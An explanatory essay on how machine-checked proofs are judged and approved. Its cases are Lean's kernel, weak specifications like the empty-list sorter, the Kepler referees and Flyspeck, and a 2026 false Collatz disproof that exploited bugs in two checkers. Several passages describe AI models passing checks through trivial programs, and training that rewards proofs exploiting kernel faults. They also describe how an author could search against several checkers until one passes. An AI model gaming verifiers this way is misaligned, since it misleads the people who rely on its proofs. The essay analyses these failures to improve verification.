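# Human checks of machine-produced proofs, and why a passed check is not an approval

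## Checking a machine-produced proof and approving its use

A machine-produced proof is a proof that a computer program, now often an AI system, has found or written wholly or largely on its own. Some of these proofs establish mathematical theorems, and others establish that software meets its specification, an exact statement of what the software must do. Mathematicians had to decide how to judge one in 1998, when Thomas Hales announced a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres. They faced the same problem in August 2026, when OpenAI published ten results from an internal AI model, each with a proof that a computer could check.

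A human check of a machine-produced proof is a person's own examination of the proof, the statement it proves or the assumptions behind it, and it ends in a report of findings. Approval is a decision, by someone with the authority to make it, that a result may be published in a journal, receive a prize or be put into use. The word "verified" tends to blur this difference. An engineer who finds nothing wrong with a proof may have no power to release anything, while a manager with that power can release software that nobody has checked.

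### How a computer checks a proof

A proof assistant is software in which people or programs write statements and proofs in a language strict enough for a computer to check every step. Lean is one; Rocq and Isabelle are others. A very small theorem in Lean looks like this:

```
theorem adding_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by rfl
```

The formal statement, that n + 0 equals n for every natural number n, comes just before the `:=` sign. The proof comes after the sign and is a single command, `rfl`, which makes Lean compute both sides and compare them. Serious proofs can run to many thousands of lines, and people mostly write them using commands like this, which Lean users call tactics, rather than bare logical steps.

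The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* lists the several stages of compiling the file. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, Lean expands shorthand into plainer syntax, and a stage called elaboration translates the result into a much simpler core language. In the core language, a statement is a type, roughly a description of a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects finished proofs, then works out the proof object's type and compares it with the type the author claimed. If the two match, the kernel accepts the theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a handbook for people who want to write their own checkers, describes this step in detail.

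How the proof was produced makes no difference to this check. A tactic may have bugs, or a language model may have made ten thousand attempts. The Lean Language Reference points out that a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the whole system, because every tactic has to produce an object for the kernel to check. The kernel is also small enough for outsiders to write an independent checker, a separate program that re-checks an exported copy of the proof.

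Lean users can leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`, and they can declare axioms, which Lean takes as true without proof. A double tick appears beside an accepted theorem even when an earlier result it depends on still contains `sorry`. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends listing the axioms the theorem depends on. Three axioms are standard, and any others need an explanation.

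The same guide puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category, alongside deliberate attempts to cheat, and recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk cases of this kind. Someone writes the statement in a separate, trusted file, and comparator checks whether the submitted proof establishes that statement using only permitted axioms. Users can also turn on a second kernel, Nanoda, according to the tool's page in Lean's package registry. Even then, they have to place some trust in the logic, the programs and the hardware. Kernel bugs do occur; for example, two checking programs accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. But a wrong result gets through only if a wrong proof happens to hit such a bug. The blog post *Automation and Validation* describes proving the wrong thing as the more likely danger.

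### Four questions about one proof

Anyone holding a proof that Lean has accepted can still ask four things:

- Does each step follow?
- Does the formal statement say what its author meant?
- Do its assumptions hold in the world?
- Should anyone act on the result?

A machine check, meaning acceptance by a kernel or an independent checker, shows only whether the steps follow, but it does so far more reliably than a human reader. A human check can also cover the steps, for example by reading the argument or inspecting the list of axioms, as well as what the statement means and whether the assumptions are true. The approver decides whether to act on the result.

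A reader new to the field is most likely to go wrong in judging what a proved statement means. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it, without proving anything about the actual Riemann Hypothesis. The name has no effect on the kernel. For some famous problems, Lean's shared mathematics library contains statements that its maintainers have compared with the mathematics. For anything else, the guide recommends having a Lean expert confirm the match. The mismatch can also be deliberate. *Type Checking in Lean 4* mentions that an author might redefine a term deep in the supporting files, where no referee will look, or swap in look-alike characters.

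Software can also pass every proof check and still be wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an implementation of FrodoKEM, a cryptographic scheme, in which one routine encoded two bits per coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Every proof obligation passed, and only known-answer tests on the larger versions revealed the fault.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that a machine cannot, even in principle, settle whether a formal statement matches an informal question. A mechanical check would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to check whether that version matches the original. The regress stops only when a person judges that a formal statement means the same thing as an informal one. The computer scientist Alan Perlis made the point more briefly: "One can't proceed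 from the informal to the formal by formal means" (quoted in a programming textbook hosted by Princeton University).

This seems right about proof but somewhat too strong about machines. The regress shows that checking ends in a judgement, but it leaves open who or what makes that judgement. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) had one language model translate formal statements into plain English without seeing the original requirement, and had another compare the translation with the requirement. The average of the share of faithful statements the tool accepted and the share of faulty ones it flagged was between 87.9% and 93.1% across four formal languages. The tool is useful to a human reader, but it is wrong about one time in ten, an error rate nobody would tolerate in a kernel.

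A person checking a machine-produced proof may not have to read much. Kallel and El Louadi measured the ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026 and found 20.6 megabytes of proof against 55.6 kilobytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the statements used 218 definitions of their own instead of the shared library's, and a reader has to compare each of those with the standard notion. OpenAI recorded the review status as "agent-reviewed".

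Assumptions about the world need separate attention, because a statement can match the written requirement and still be useless if its assumptions are unrealistic. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) uses a distinction that the software researchers Zave and Jackson drew between requirements, specifications and domain assumptions. Domain assumptions are claims about the surroundings in which the software will run. *Automation and Validation* gives an example from work for Amazon's drone programme, where formally verified collision-avoidance software was guaranteed to work only if the two aircraft flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. Checking the proof would not reveal this problem, because the theorem is true, so someone who knows how drones fly has to notice that the assumptions are unrealistic.

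The decision to act on a result then depends on all of this and on much else, including the resources needed to use it, who bears the loss if it is wrong, and whether it is interesting enough to publish.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Amster and colleagues open their paper with a case small enough to follow all the way through. The requirement is to sort a list. The specification demands that the output be in increasing order, and its author forgets to demand that the output contain the same items as the input. In Lean, a program and a proof that it meets this specification could look as follows:

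```
def mySort (input : List Int) : List Int := []

theorem mySort_in_order (input : List Int) :
    (mySort input).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program ignores its input and returns `[]`, the empty list. The theorem is that, for every input, each item of the output is less than or equal to every later item. This holds because an empty list has no items to be out of order. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, and the user sees the double tick. Lean also warns that `mySort` never uses its variable `input`, but the warning does not affect the proof. The program provably meets its specification even though it discards all its data.

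A careful reader starts from the words "sort a list" and asks what a bad program could get away with. Returning nothing comes to mind fairly quickly. The repair takes more thought. Suppose the reader asks for the output to have the same length as the input. The University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification*, a lecture slide, has a program that defeats this by overwriting the array with the numbers 1 to n. Suppose instead that the reader asks for the same values to appear. Then a program could turn [3, 3, 1] into [1, 3] and lose a duplicate. The clause that works is that the output must be a permutation of the input, a rearrangement with nothing lost and nothing added:

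```
(mySort input).Perm input
```

With that clause in the specification, no valid proof exists for the empty-list program.

The reader's report might also raise points that the requirement leaves open. For example, a payroll office that has its records in order of name and now sorts them by department probably wants the names within each department to stay in order, which a permutation clause does not guarantee. The report should also record that anyone who relies on the compiled program is assuming that the compiler and the machine work correctly, because the theorem is only about `mySort` as Lean defines it.

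Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and had them write both the program and the proof. One specification, for sorting a list and removing duplicates, required that a value be in the output exactly when it was in the input *and* occurred once in the output. If the output is empty, both sides of "exactly when" are false for every value, so the condition holds. One model wrote a program that returned the empty list, along with a proof, and Lean accepted it. The file included a worked example with six numbers in the expected output, but the example was in a comment, which Lean ignores.

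Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful outputs by hand, five for each language and data source, and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations. The sample is small and comes from one benchmark, so the percentages may not generalize.

Suppose the payroll office's reader reports that the corrected specification is sound, with a note about the order of names. The approver must still decide whether to use the new program. The theorem does not cover speed, and a correct sorting program can be far too slow on a long list. The existing program may be good enough, or the order of names may matter so much that the office should wait. An approver could even allow the flawed version in a demonstration where nobody needs the data, knowing that the clause is missing. That would be a decision about risk, and it would not change the reader's finding.

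### Three designs for a human check

Organisations can connect the checker's finding to the approver's decision in three ways. With an advisory check, the finding informs the approver but does not bind anyone. With a blocking check, a failure stops the release, but a pass does not permit it. In the third design, the checker's signature is itself the approval.

| Design | Check passes | Check fails | Check is inconclusive |
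|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The approver decides, and may refuse | The approver decides, and may go ahead | The approver decides, knowing what the checker could not settle |
| Blocking | The approver decides, and may refuse | The release stops, whatever the approver prefers | Depends on the rules: the release waits, or the approver decides |
| Confers approval | The result has approval at once | The result has no approval | No approval until the checker reaches a finding |

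Inconclusive results need more care than they usually get. The rule "no release after a failed check" lets a proof with an unfinished check go to the approver, whereas "no release without a passed check" does not, and people may well use the two wordings interchangeably.

In the payroll case, if the check is advisory, someone can overrule a reader who finds the missing clause. If the check is blocking, the program stays out of use until someone repairs the specification and the reader checks it again. If passing the check also approves the program for use, the reader has to weigh speed, cost and everything else an approver would have weighed, or nobody will. Aviation and nuclear rules assign checking and approval to different people.

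### Independence and rubber-stamp review

Under any of these designs, the finding is worth more if the checker is independent, meaning that they did not produce the work, do not answer to those who did, and reach a finding before seeing theirs. *Who Verifies the Builder?* explains that IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying systems and software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, so it also matters who pays for the check.

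Producers make poor checkers of their own work because they bring the same assumptions to the check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when the same process writes both the code and its tests, the tests will confirm that the program matches the assumptions behind the code. The author of the faulty sorting specification knows that sorting keeps the items, and so may not notice that the clause requiring this is missing.

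Seeing someone else's answer first can do similar damage. When Amster and colleagues gave their translating model the requirement before it described the formal statement, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The effect was modest, and they measured it on models, not people. Even checkers who work separately may miss the same error. *Who Verifies the Builder?* cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently developed versions of a program failed in correlated ways.

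A rubber-stamp review is one that someone records as done but that could not, as carried out, have found a serious fault. In the sorting example, a reviewer does this by seeing the double tick, reading the name `mySort_in_order` and signing. *Don’t Trust. Verify* (Rochia, 2026), an opinion piece by a company founder, describes how this happens in offices: an analyst short of time judges whether an AI system's output looks plausible, and the organisation rewards the analyst for moving on. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants, also makes such reviews more likely.

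Whether a review is a rubber stamp depends on what it could have found, so a ten-second sign-off is one even if the program is correct, and a review can miss an error without being one. *AuXSpec* (2026), a paper on having models write program specifications, includes a human review of 300 benchmark problems. The reviewers found 12 of the 14 specification errors that eventually turned up. The automated part of the process had missed nine of those 12, and in each of the nine a theorem had already been proved against the wrong statement. The reviewers missed the other two errors, which were discovered only when someone tried to prove the programs correct.

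## The Kepler conjecture: published without full certification

The editors of the Annals of Mathematics, one of the most prestigious journals in the field, approved a proof of the Kepler conjecture for publication after the referees said they could not finish checking it. The usual worry about human checks is the reverse, that someone will take a passed check for an approval.

Johannes Kepler asserted in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs. This arrangement, the face-centred cubic packing, fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. Its prose part reduces the question about infinitely many balls to one about a single ball and its near neighbours, and encodes every possible counterexample as a graph, a network of points and lines. The rest of the proof uses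 computer programs. One listed all the graphs that could come from a counterexample, and a second ruled them out one by one by showing that the distances and angles each would need are impossible. A third proved the many inequalities on which the argument relies.

The submission contained 250 pages of conventional argument and over 3 gigabytes of code and data, according to the mathematics magazine *Plus*. In *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture*, Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009) counted well over 50,000 lines of code in Hales's own programs, and Ferguson had done many of the calculations with a separate 137,000 lines.

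### Four years of refereeing

The Annals approached Hales for the paper in 1998. The review began with a conference, the Institute for Advanced Study's *Workshop on Discrete Geometry and the Kepler Problem* (1999), which the Hungarian geometer Gábor Fejes Tóth organised that January. The confirmed participants included Wu-Yi Hsiang, whose own claimed proof Hales had rebutted in print with counterexamples. Fejes Tóth then led a panel of 12 referees, who did most of their work in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. They checked particular assertions in detail and ran some computer experiments.

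After four years Fejes Tóth reported that he was 99% certain the proof was correct, but that the panel could not completely certify it. The figure describes his confidence, not how much of the proof the panel had read. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the Annals, explained the outcome at a Royal Society meeting that Plus reported. The journal had hoped to build trust in computer-assisted proofs by verifying this one completely, but "we failed", he said. Wherever the referees looked, they found things just as Hales had described them, but there was too much to look at. MacPherson borrowed the mathematician Ian Stewart's comparison of the proof to a telephone directory, in which nobody can check every entry. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that the referees "became exhausted and quit".

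*Full proof?*, in Times Higher Education, reports that the editors disagreed sharply about whether to declare their reservations and settled for a general statement about computer-based proofs. The statement, still on the Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board* page, promises traditional refereeing for the human part of such a proof. Referees might not check the computer part line by line, but they look at how the authors have guarded against error, for example with redundant calculations. The Annals published its paper in 2005. The full proof filled an issue of Discrete and Computational Geometry in 2006. In the foreword, the editors admitted that the proof's nature "makes it hard for humans to check every step reliably".

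The check was advisory and inconclusive, so the decision belonged to the editors. Publishing seems defensible because it let others examine the argument. The general statement was the weaker part of the decision, because readers could not learn from a policy on computer proofs that the referees of this particular proof had given up.

The referees missed a gap in the proof despite a four-year review. Hales and colleagues reported in 2009 that one argument in the original proof was incomplete. It was supposed to show that certain regions could be treated as simple polygons without loss of generality, and the repair took about 13 pages. The gap was in the mathematical text, which Plus had described as successfully checked. The computer part, which had been the main worry, held up better. A later formalisation found a bug in the program that listed the graphs, but the original run had never triggered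 it, so the list was right.

### The Flyspeck project

Hales had grown frustrated well before publication. In January 2003 he announced a project to give a formal proof of the conjecture, partly, as he later wrote, "in an effort to bypass the referees". He called it Flyspeck, from the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". The 2017 published version of *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* dates the project's official completion to 10 August 2014.

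Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, a preprint with 22 authors, describe what they formalised. They worked mainly in HOL Light, a proof assistant whose kernel runs to a few hundred lines, and represented a packing of balls of radius 1 by the set of their centres, any two of which must be at least 2 apart. The formal statement is that for every packing there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of centres inside a sphere of radius r is at most

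π r³/√18 + c r².

A reader can check by hand that this is Kepler's claim. The large sphere has r³ times the volume of one ball, so if it contains n centres, the balls fill roughly n/r³ of it. Dividing the bound by r³ gives n/r³ ≤ π/√18 + c/r, and the last term approaches zero as the sphere grows. The c term accounts for balls that stick out at the edge, since their number grows only like r². Hales writes that the team took care to keep measure, the general theory of volume, out of the statement, which leaves a reader with fewer definitions to inspect.

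The proof was too big for a single session of HOL Light. The team obtained this theorem instead, in which `/\` means "and" and `==>` means "implies":

```
|- the_nonlinear_inequalities /\ import_tame_classification
   ==> the_kepler_conjecture
```

The theorem covers the prose argument and 43,078 linear programs, but it assumes two results proved elsewhere. The first is a collection of several hundred inequalities, which the team split into more than 23,000 pieces and proved in separate sessions, using about 5,000 processor-hours. The second is that a list of 18,762 "tame" graphs, the graphs that could come from a counterexample, is complete. The linear programs rule out these graphs. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow had proved the list complete in Isabelle, a different proof assistant, so someone had to rewrite their theorem by hand in HOL Light's language.

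Hales estimates that the project took 20 work years and produced half a million lines of proof scripts. At least three parties have checked all of it by computer: the team, the computer scientist Josef Urban and an anonymous referee. The referee in 1999 had no comparable way to check the whole proof. But Hales and his collaborators also rebuilt the argument as they went, correcting hundreds of small errors, and they say they verified a different proof of the same theorem, not the 1998 proof.

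### How to audit a formal proof

Hales and colleagues write that a proof assistant "largely cuts the mathematical referees out of the verification process", yet they still ask for a human audit. Most of it needs a trained user of the software and only a little needs a specialist in the mathematics. Drawing on work by Mark Adams, a member of the team, they set out these steps:

1. Run the proof scripts and see that they produce the claimed theorem.
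2. Read the definitions and decide whether the final theorem means what mathematicians understand by the Kepler conjecture.
3. Look for axioms that someone has added without approval.
4. Examine the proof assistant itself, including its syntax and the way it displays results, for foul play.
5. Compare the hand-written HOL Light version of the graph theorem with the Isabelle original.
6. Confirm that both systems use the same list of graphs.
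7. Inspect the modified copy of HOL Light that assembled the thousands of inequalities into one theorem.

The last three steps are specific to Flyspeck. For the fourth step, Adams tells auditors to assume malicious intent and disregard the argument that an innocent mistake would be improbable. This seemed a little paranoid in 2014, when colleagues were writing the proofs, but it suits a proof from an unreviewed AI system well.

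The fifth step matters most. The team called the hand translation its greatest vulnerability to error, although it involves only rote copying. Rerunning the scripts cannot expose a mistake there, because each system would keep proving its own version. In his retrospective, Hales still calls the translation the project's weakest link. He says that two colleagues have since produced another, partly automated translation, and that someone needs to check whether it agrees with his.

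Robert Pollack had worked out the general form of such an audit years earlier, in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997). He asks how you could come to believe Fermat's Last Theorem if you were given computer files said to contain a formal proof. (Such a proof now exists, as Math Scholar reports in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*.) He separates two questions. One of them, "Is it a theorem?", is formal, and a machine can answer it. To trust the answer, you read a small proof-checking program until you understand it, then run it on the files. Your belief then rests on your understanding of the checker, even though you never read the proof.

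A person has to answer "What theorem is it?" Pollack says this auditor must read the formal statement, any outstanding assumptions, and every definition on which the statement depends, directly or indirectly. The auditor must also understand the logic and trust the software that displays these items, but can skip all the other lemmas, however many there are.

Most of this reading is short for Flyspeck. To help, the team also supplied a theorem that relates the basic notions to familiar facts, for instance that HOL Light's π obeys the usual series for π/4 with the expected error. But the graph theorem is an unproved assumption in HOL Light, so by Pollack's rule the auditor must also read that theorem and its definitions of "plane graph" and "tame". These definitions are much harder to read. The Isabelle proof defines a plane graph as anything a certain algorithm can draw, and Hales recalls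 having to verify a translation of a translation of a translation of his own old Java program.

### Whether a proof needs human readers

Pollack was answering a 1979 paper by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. They held that a proof raises our confidence in a theorem only after the mathematical community has worked on it. They thought that a machine-checked proof cannot gain credibility gradually, and that we believe it "blindly as a pure act of faith, or not at all".

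Besides checking its steps, readers of an ordinary proof teach it, shorten it, and use the result in their own work, where a false lemma sooner or later contradicts something they know. None of this happens to a proof file that nobody opens. This concern partly applies to Flyspeck, since the team stated most of its lemmas as narrowly as the job allowed, and Hales concedes that others could not easily reuse the project without further work.

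Thomas Tymoczko's objection, also from 1979, does not depend on how often errors occur. It concerned the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours suffice for any map, and which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved by using a computer to check a large number of cases. Mathematicians know an ordinary theorem by following what philosophers call a surveyable proof, one that a person can take in as a whole. No mathematician had surveyed this proof. Tymoczko concluded that a computer experiment filled a gap in it, so people knew the theorem the way they know a result in physics.

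Defenders of formal proof reply that human readers tire and miss errors, and the Kepler review supports them. Twelve expert referees exhausted themselves over four years, and the formalisers still had hundreds of small corrections to make. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in 1980 that traditional proofs also rest on the empirical assumption that people have done the calculations correctly. Requiring proofs to be surveyable would also exclude some mathematics that nearly everyone accepts, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages by many mathematicians and is too long for any individual to take in.

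Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, adds that it is harder to get a proof past a machine than past a knowledgeable mathematician, and that some formal languages are designed for people to read. But in an online discussion with Makarius (2016) and others, Mark Adams noted that readable scripts help little with highly automated steps like Flyspeck's inequalities. Pollack's reply to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis is the most useful one. He accepts that belief needs a community but gives that community a different role. Many people can read and rerun small independent checkers, and argue over the statement. He also concedes to Tymoczko that trust in a machine depends on physics in a way that trust in one's own reasoning does not.

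The defenders of computer proofs have clearly won the narrow argument over whether each step follows. But people found the worst error in the Kepler proof while rewriting the text in enough detail to formalise it, when the formalisation of that text had barely begun. Having to spell everything out made them better readers than the referees had been. Tymoczko's side has fared much better on whether unread proofs give understanding, since a proof containing 43,078 linear programs could not explain much to anyone.

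In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* (2025), Tanswell and Berg extend the argument to proofs that language models write. They distinguish being justified in believing a theorem from having properly mathematical justification. Some tests for prime numbers, for example, can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes, but mathematicians still do not count the result as a proof. So better reliability alone would not give a model's proofs that kind of justification. Their main argument resembles a puzzle about rule-following associated with Wittgenstein and Kripke, in which someone who has always added correctly may be following a different rule that departs from addition at the next sum. Similarly, they argue, we cannot be confident that a model has the same concepts as human mathematicians, whatever its record. They think human checking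 does not help, because a model's proof is harder to check than a person's. They do not think computer verification solves the problem either.

This worry goes too far for a short proof. If an expert has followed every line and is convinced, it is hard to see why it should matter where the lines came from. The worry also seems too strong when a person wrote the formal statement and a kernel accepted the proof, because what was proved then doesn't depend on how well the model understands the concepts. The worry is serious when the model also writes the statement and the definitions, or when the proof runs to millions of lines and people will read only the statement.

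### Sphere packing in 2026

Maryna Viazovska solved the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions in 2016. The densest packing centres the spheres on the E8 lattice, a highly symmetric set of points. She received the Fields Medal in 2022, so here too approval came long before any machine check. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the formal proof's development. Sidharth Hariharan and Viazovska began it in Lean in March 2024. By early 2026 the team had a detailed written plan (a blueprint) and about 20,000 lines of code. Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., then finished the proof in five days, bringing the total to about 80,000 lines, which a later pass cut to 60,000.

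Math, Inc. (2026) compared this with the more than a decade that Kepler's conjecture took. The speed is remarkable, but the two jobs differ a good deal. Viazovska's proof involves far less computation than Flyspeck, and Gauss started from two years of human planning and from libraries that did not exist in 2003. The 24-dimensional case is perhaps better evidence of what Gauss can do. According to Avigad's *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), the company had Gauss verify that result without further input from the team, although the result builds on the eight-dimensional one.

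Avigad reports that the team had welcomed AI contributions but had not expected a company to complete the theorem for show, which the mathematician Matt Ballard called "drive-by proving". Nobody had doubted Viazovska's result. The participants wanted to understand it better and to build libraries that others could use, but Gauss's code was repetitive and sometimes proved trivialities such as 4 = 2 + 2. Cleaning it up was harder than generating it, and Hariharan and colleagues were still investigating how closely the machine's proof follows the one they had planned. The team's complaint resembles that of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis.

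Pollack's reading list is short here, because people had written the main definitions and the statement before Gauss started. In Lean, a packing has a set of centres and a minimum separation between them, and each ball has a radius of half that separation. If the definition had mistakenly used the full separation as the radius, the balls around the E8 points would overlap and cover all of eight-dimensional space, giving a density of 1. No density can exceed 1, so E8 would still be optimal, and Lean would accept a nearly trivial theorem named `MainTheorem`. The formal statement equates the best possible density with E8's but leaves out the actual value, π⁴/384 or about 0.25, which would have exposed the mistake. The team's definition is correct, but only a person reading it could have established that.

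Morrison's *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)* poses the conjecture as an evaluation problem in Lean, with the density π/√18 written into the statement. A proof entirely in Lean would not need the hand translation that Hales still wants someone to check.

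## The false Collatz disproof that two checking programs accepted

Pollack's auditor can skip most of a formal proof because a trusted program has checked the steps. But in July 2026, Lean's kernel and the independent checker Nanoda both accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

The proof concerned the Collatz conjecture. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the episode, introduces the conjecture with a simple procedure. The procedure starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd, then repeats with the result. Starting from 6 gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture, which has been open for nearly a century, is that every starting number reaches 1. Disproving it would require showing that at least one never does.

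### Four days in July

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, wrote a postmortem of the episode, much of which skybrian reproduced in a forum post, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a repository with a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry` placeholders. Lean's kernel and a roughly week-old version of Nanoda both accepted it.

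On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported it as issue 14576. In Lean, `False` is a statement that can't be proved if the system is sound, and every other statement follows from it. Anyone could therefore have used the same bug to prove that the Collatz conjecture is true, or that 1 equals 2. The Lean team posted a fix an hour after the report, Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

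Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) credit Kumar with discovering the fault and Gopinathan with reporting it. Kumar probably knew that his proof relied on a bug. In the post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, bet on whether such a trick will soon fool experts. According to a remark accompanying the post, Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" in launching his company, which uses Candle, a proof checker he co-wrote that has its own proof of correctness. On that account, he meant the repository as a demonstration, and it was rather effective.

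### What the two programs missed

The fault in Lean's kernel was in how it checked data types whose definitions use the type being defined inside another type. For example, a family tree can be defined as a person together with a list of smaller family trees. The kernel handles such a definition by generating a simpler auxiliary one and checking that. If the original definition supplied a piece of information that none of the data used, the auxiliary version left it out, so the kernel never checked it and could miss a nonsensical expression there.

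People writing ordinary Lean code could not trigger this fault by accident, because the part of Lean that processes their text makes the missing check. Triggering it took a metaprogram, which is code that runs inside Lean and can pass definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura describes the fault as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory.

Nanoda did check the piece that Lean's kernel skipped, but for one kind of expression it did not verify the name of the type involved. That piece of the disproof contained an expression that old versions of Nanoda wrongly accepted because of this fault. Jeremy Chen had already reported the fault, and the fix was a week old when Gopinathan filed his report.

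De Moura's postmortem describes the two bugs as unrelated. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-72844*, an entry in a public register of software vulnerabilities, gives a slightly different account, in which Lean's kernel also failed to verify the type name. If that is right, the two programs shared a weakness, and a second weakness in Lean's kernel hid it. This matters because the usual argument for running two checkers is that they are unlikely to share a weakness.

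A third checker, lean4lean, would not have helped, because its code for these data types is a port of the kernel's and had the same fault. Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean checkers, describes it on the page *Checker "lean4lean"* as "not really an independent implementation".

### One in a million

Slides that Lean (2026) published in June, before any of this happened, argue for having many kernels because a disagreement between two of them exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. After the Riemann Hypothesis announcement in November, Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* made a similar argument for the public, that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. Someone could conclude that, with enough checkers, no person needs to look at the proof.

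Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 bad proofs. (The figure is only an illustration, and the true rates are surely much lower for honest mistakes.) The chance that both accept a bad proof is

P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did).

If the two checkers fail independently, the chance that both accept a false proof is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. If the programmers found the same parts of Lean difficult, the second checker might accept a tenth of the false proofs that the first accepts, and the chance would be 1 in 10,000. If the relevant code in the second checker was copied from the first, as it was in lean4lean, the second adds no protection against a fault in that code, and the chance remains 1 in 1,000.

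Even the one-in-a-million figure applies only to bad proofs written without regard to the checkers. An author who can run both programs can keep trying and submit only what passes. In a million independent attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of passing, the probability of at least one success is about 63%. An author who knows of a fault in each program doesn't have to search blindly and can look for a single proof that exploits both faults.

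The Collatz case is a problem for the argument because, on de Moura's account, the faults were unrelated and the proof still got past both programs by combining them. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the Nanoda fault. Breitner hypothesizes that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had recently become available. If so, the same models can search several checkers and may find faults in them at about the same time.

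The search for bugs may not be deliberate. Max, who bets that a false proof will fool experts, points out that AI companies have good reason to train models on Lean problems, rewarding them when Lean accepts a proof. This training favours any proof that passes, including one that exploits a bug. He says it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the Lean faults it reported by looking for them, or whether some turned up when a model exploited them in training.

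A fault fixed in August is stronger evidence than the Collatz disproof that the checkers are not independent. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.1 (2026) describe an error in how the kernel decided whether an expression was a proposition, a statement that can have a proof. The resulting false proof also passed Nanoda, and the notes mention no second, unrelated fault. The developers believed that lean4lean, the less independent of the two alternative checkers, did not have the bug. They had to fix the error twice because another part of the kernel still contained the old test.

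Thomas complains that Lean's theory is defined implicitly by "whatever the kernel accepts", and would like a mathematical theory that people could write down. Without one, anyone writing a new checker has to treat the existing kernel as the reference for difficult cases and may copy its mistakes, which helps explain how checkers come to share errors.

### Quick repairs and public tests

Defenders of relying on several checkers can reasonably reply that the Lean team fixed the Collatz fault within hours of the report, and that anyone running an up-to-date Nanoda on 25 July would have seen it reject the disproof. The disagreement between the two checkers would have been the warning promised in Lean's slides. The lesson might be to keep both programs up to date. Repeating a machine check also takes little effort, so after a fix people can run old proofs through the new versions, whereas nobody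 could ask the Kepler referees for another four years of work.

Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (10 August 2026) list five definite soundness faults, meaning faults that could let the kernel accept a false theorem. Three did not affect people using comparator, the tool that checks a submitted proof against a trusted statement. The other two, including the Collatz fault, did affect them, but according to the notes, also running an external checker such as Nanoda would protect the user.

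The Lean Kernel Arena makes these comparisons public by running each checker on valid and invalid proofs. Its main page ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they wrongly accept, and by speed only after accuracy. In a February forum post, Breitner (2026) counted five separate checkers, three of them serious and complete. The Arena has since turned the Collatz fault into a test. *Test "nested-unused-param"* shows that 15 of 19 entries rejected the bad proof in late August, including the current versions of Lean, Nanoda and lean4lean. Lean 4.28.0, an older version, still accepts it.

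The 19 entries are not all independent. Three are versions of Lean's own kernel, and one, called parse-only, accepted the bad proof too. A checker can also pass one test and fail another. For example, rpylean rejects the Collatz test, but Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, which covers another fault from August, shows it accepting a proof of `False`. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the site cannot distinguish Nanoda's rejections from its other failures, so it records both as rejections.

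A test for a particular fault usually exists only because someone has already found the fault. The repair took only one hour from Gopinathan's report, but the kernel would have accepted a false proof for as long as the fault was present. That period matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a proof today, and nobody can measure it for undiscovered faults.

### Other faults found with AI models

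A few days before Kumar published his disproof, Patrick Hulin found a different kernel fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), dated 22 July, this fault could also yield a proof of any theorem, but only if a malicious metaprogram ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to get a false proof accepted.

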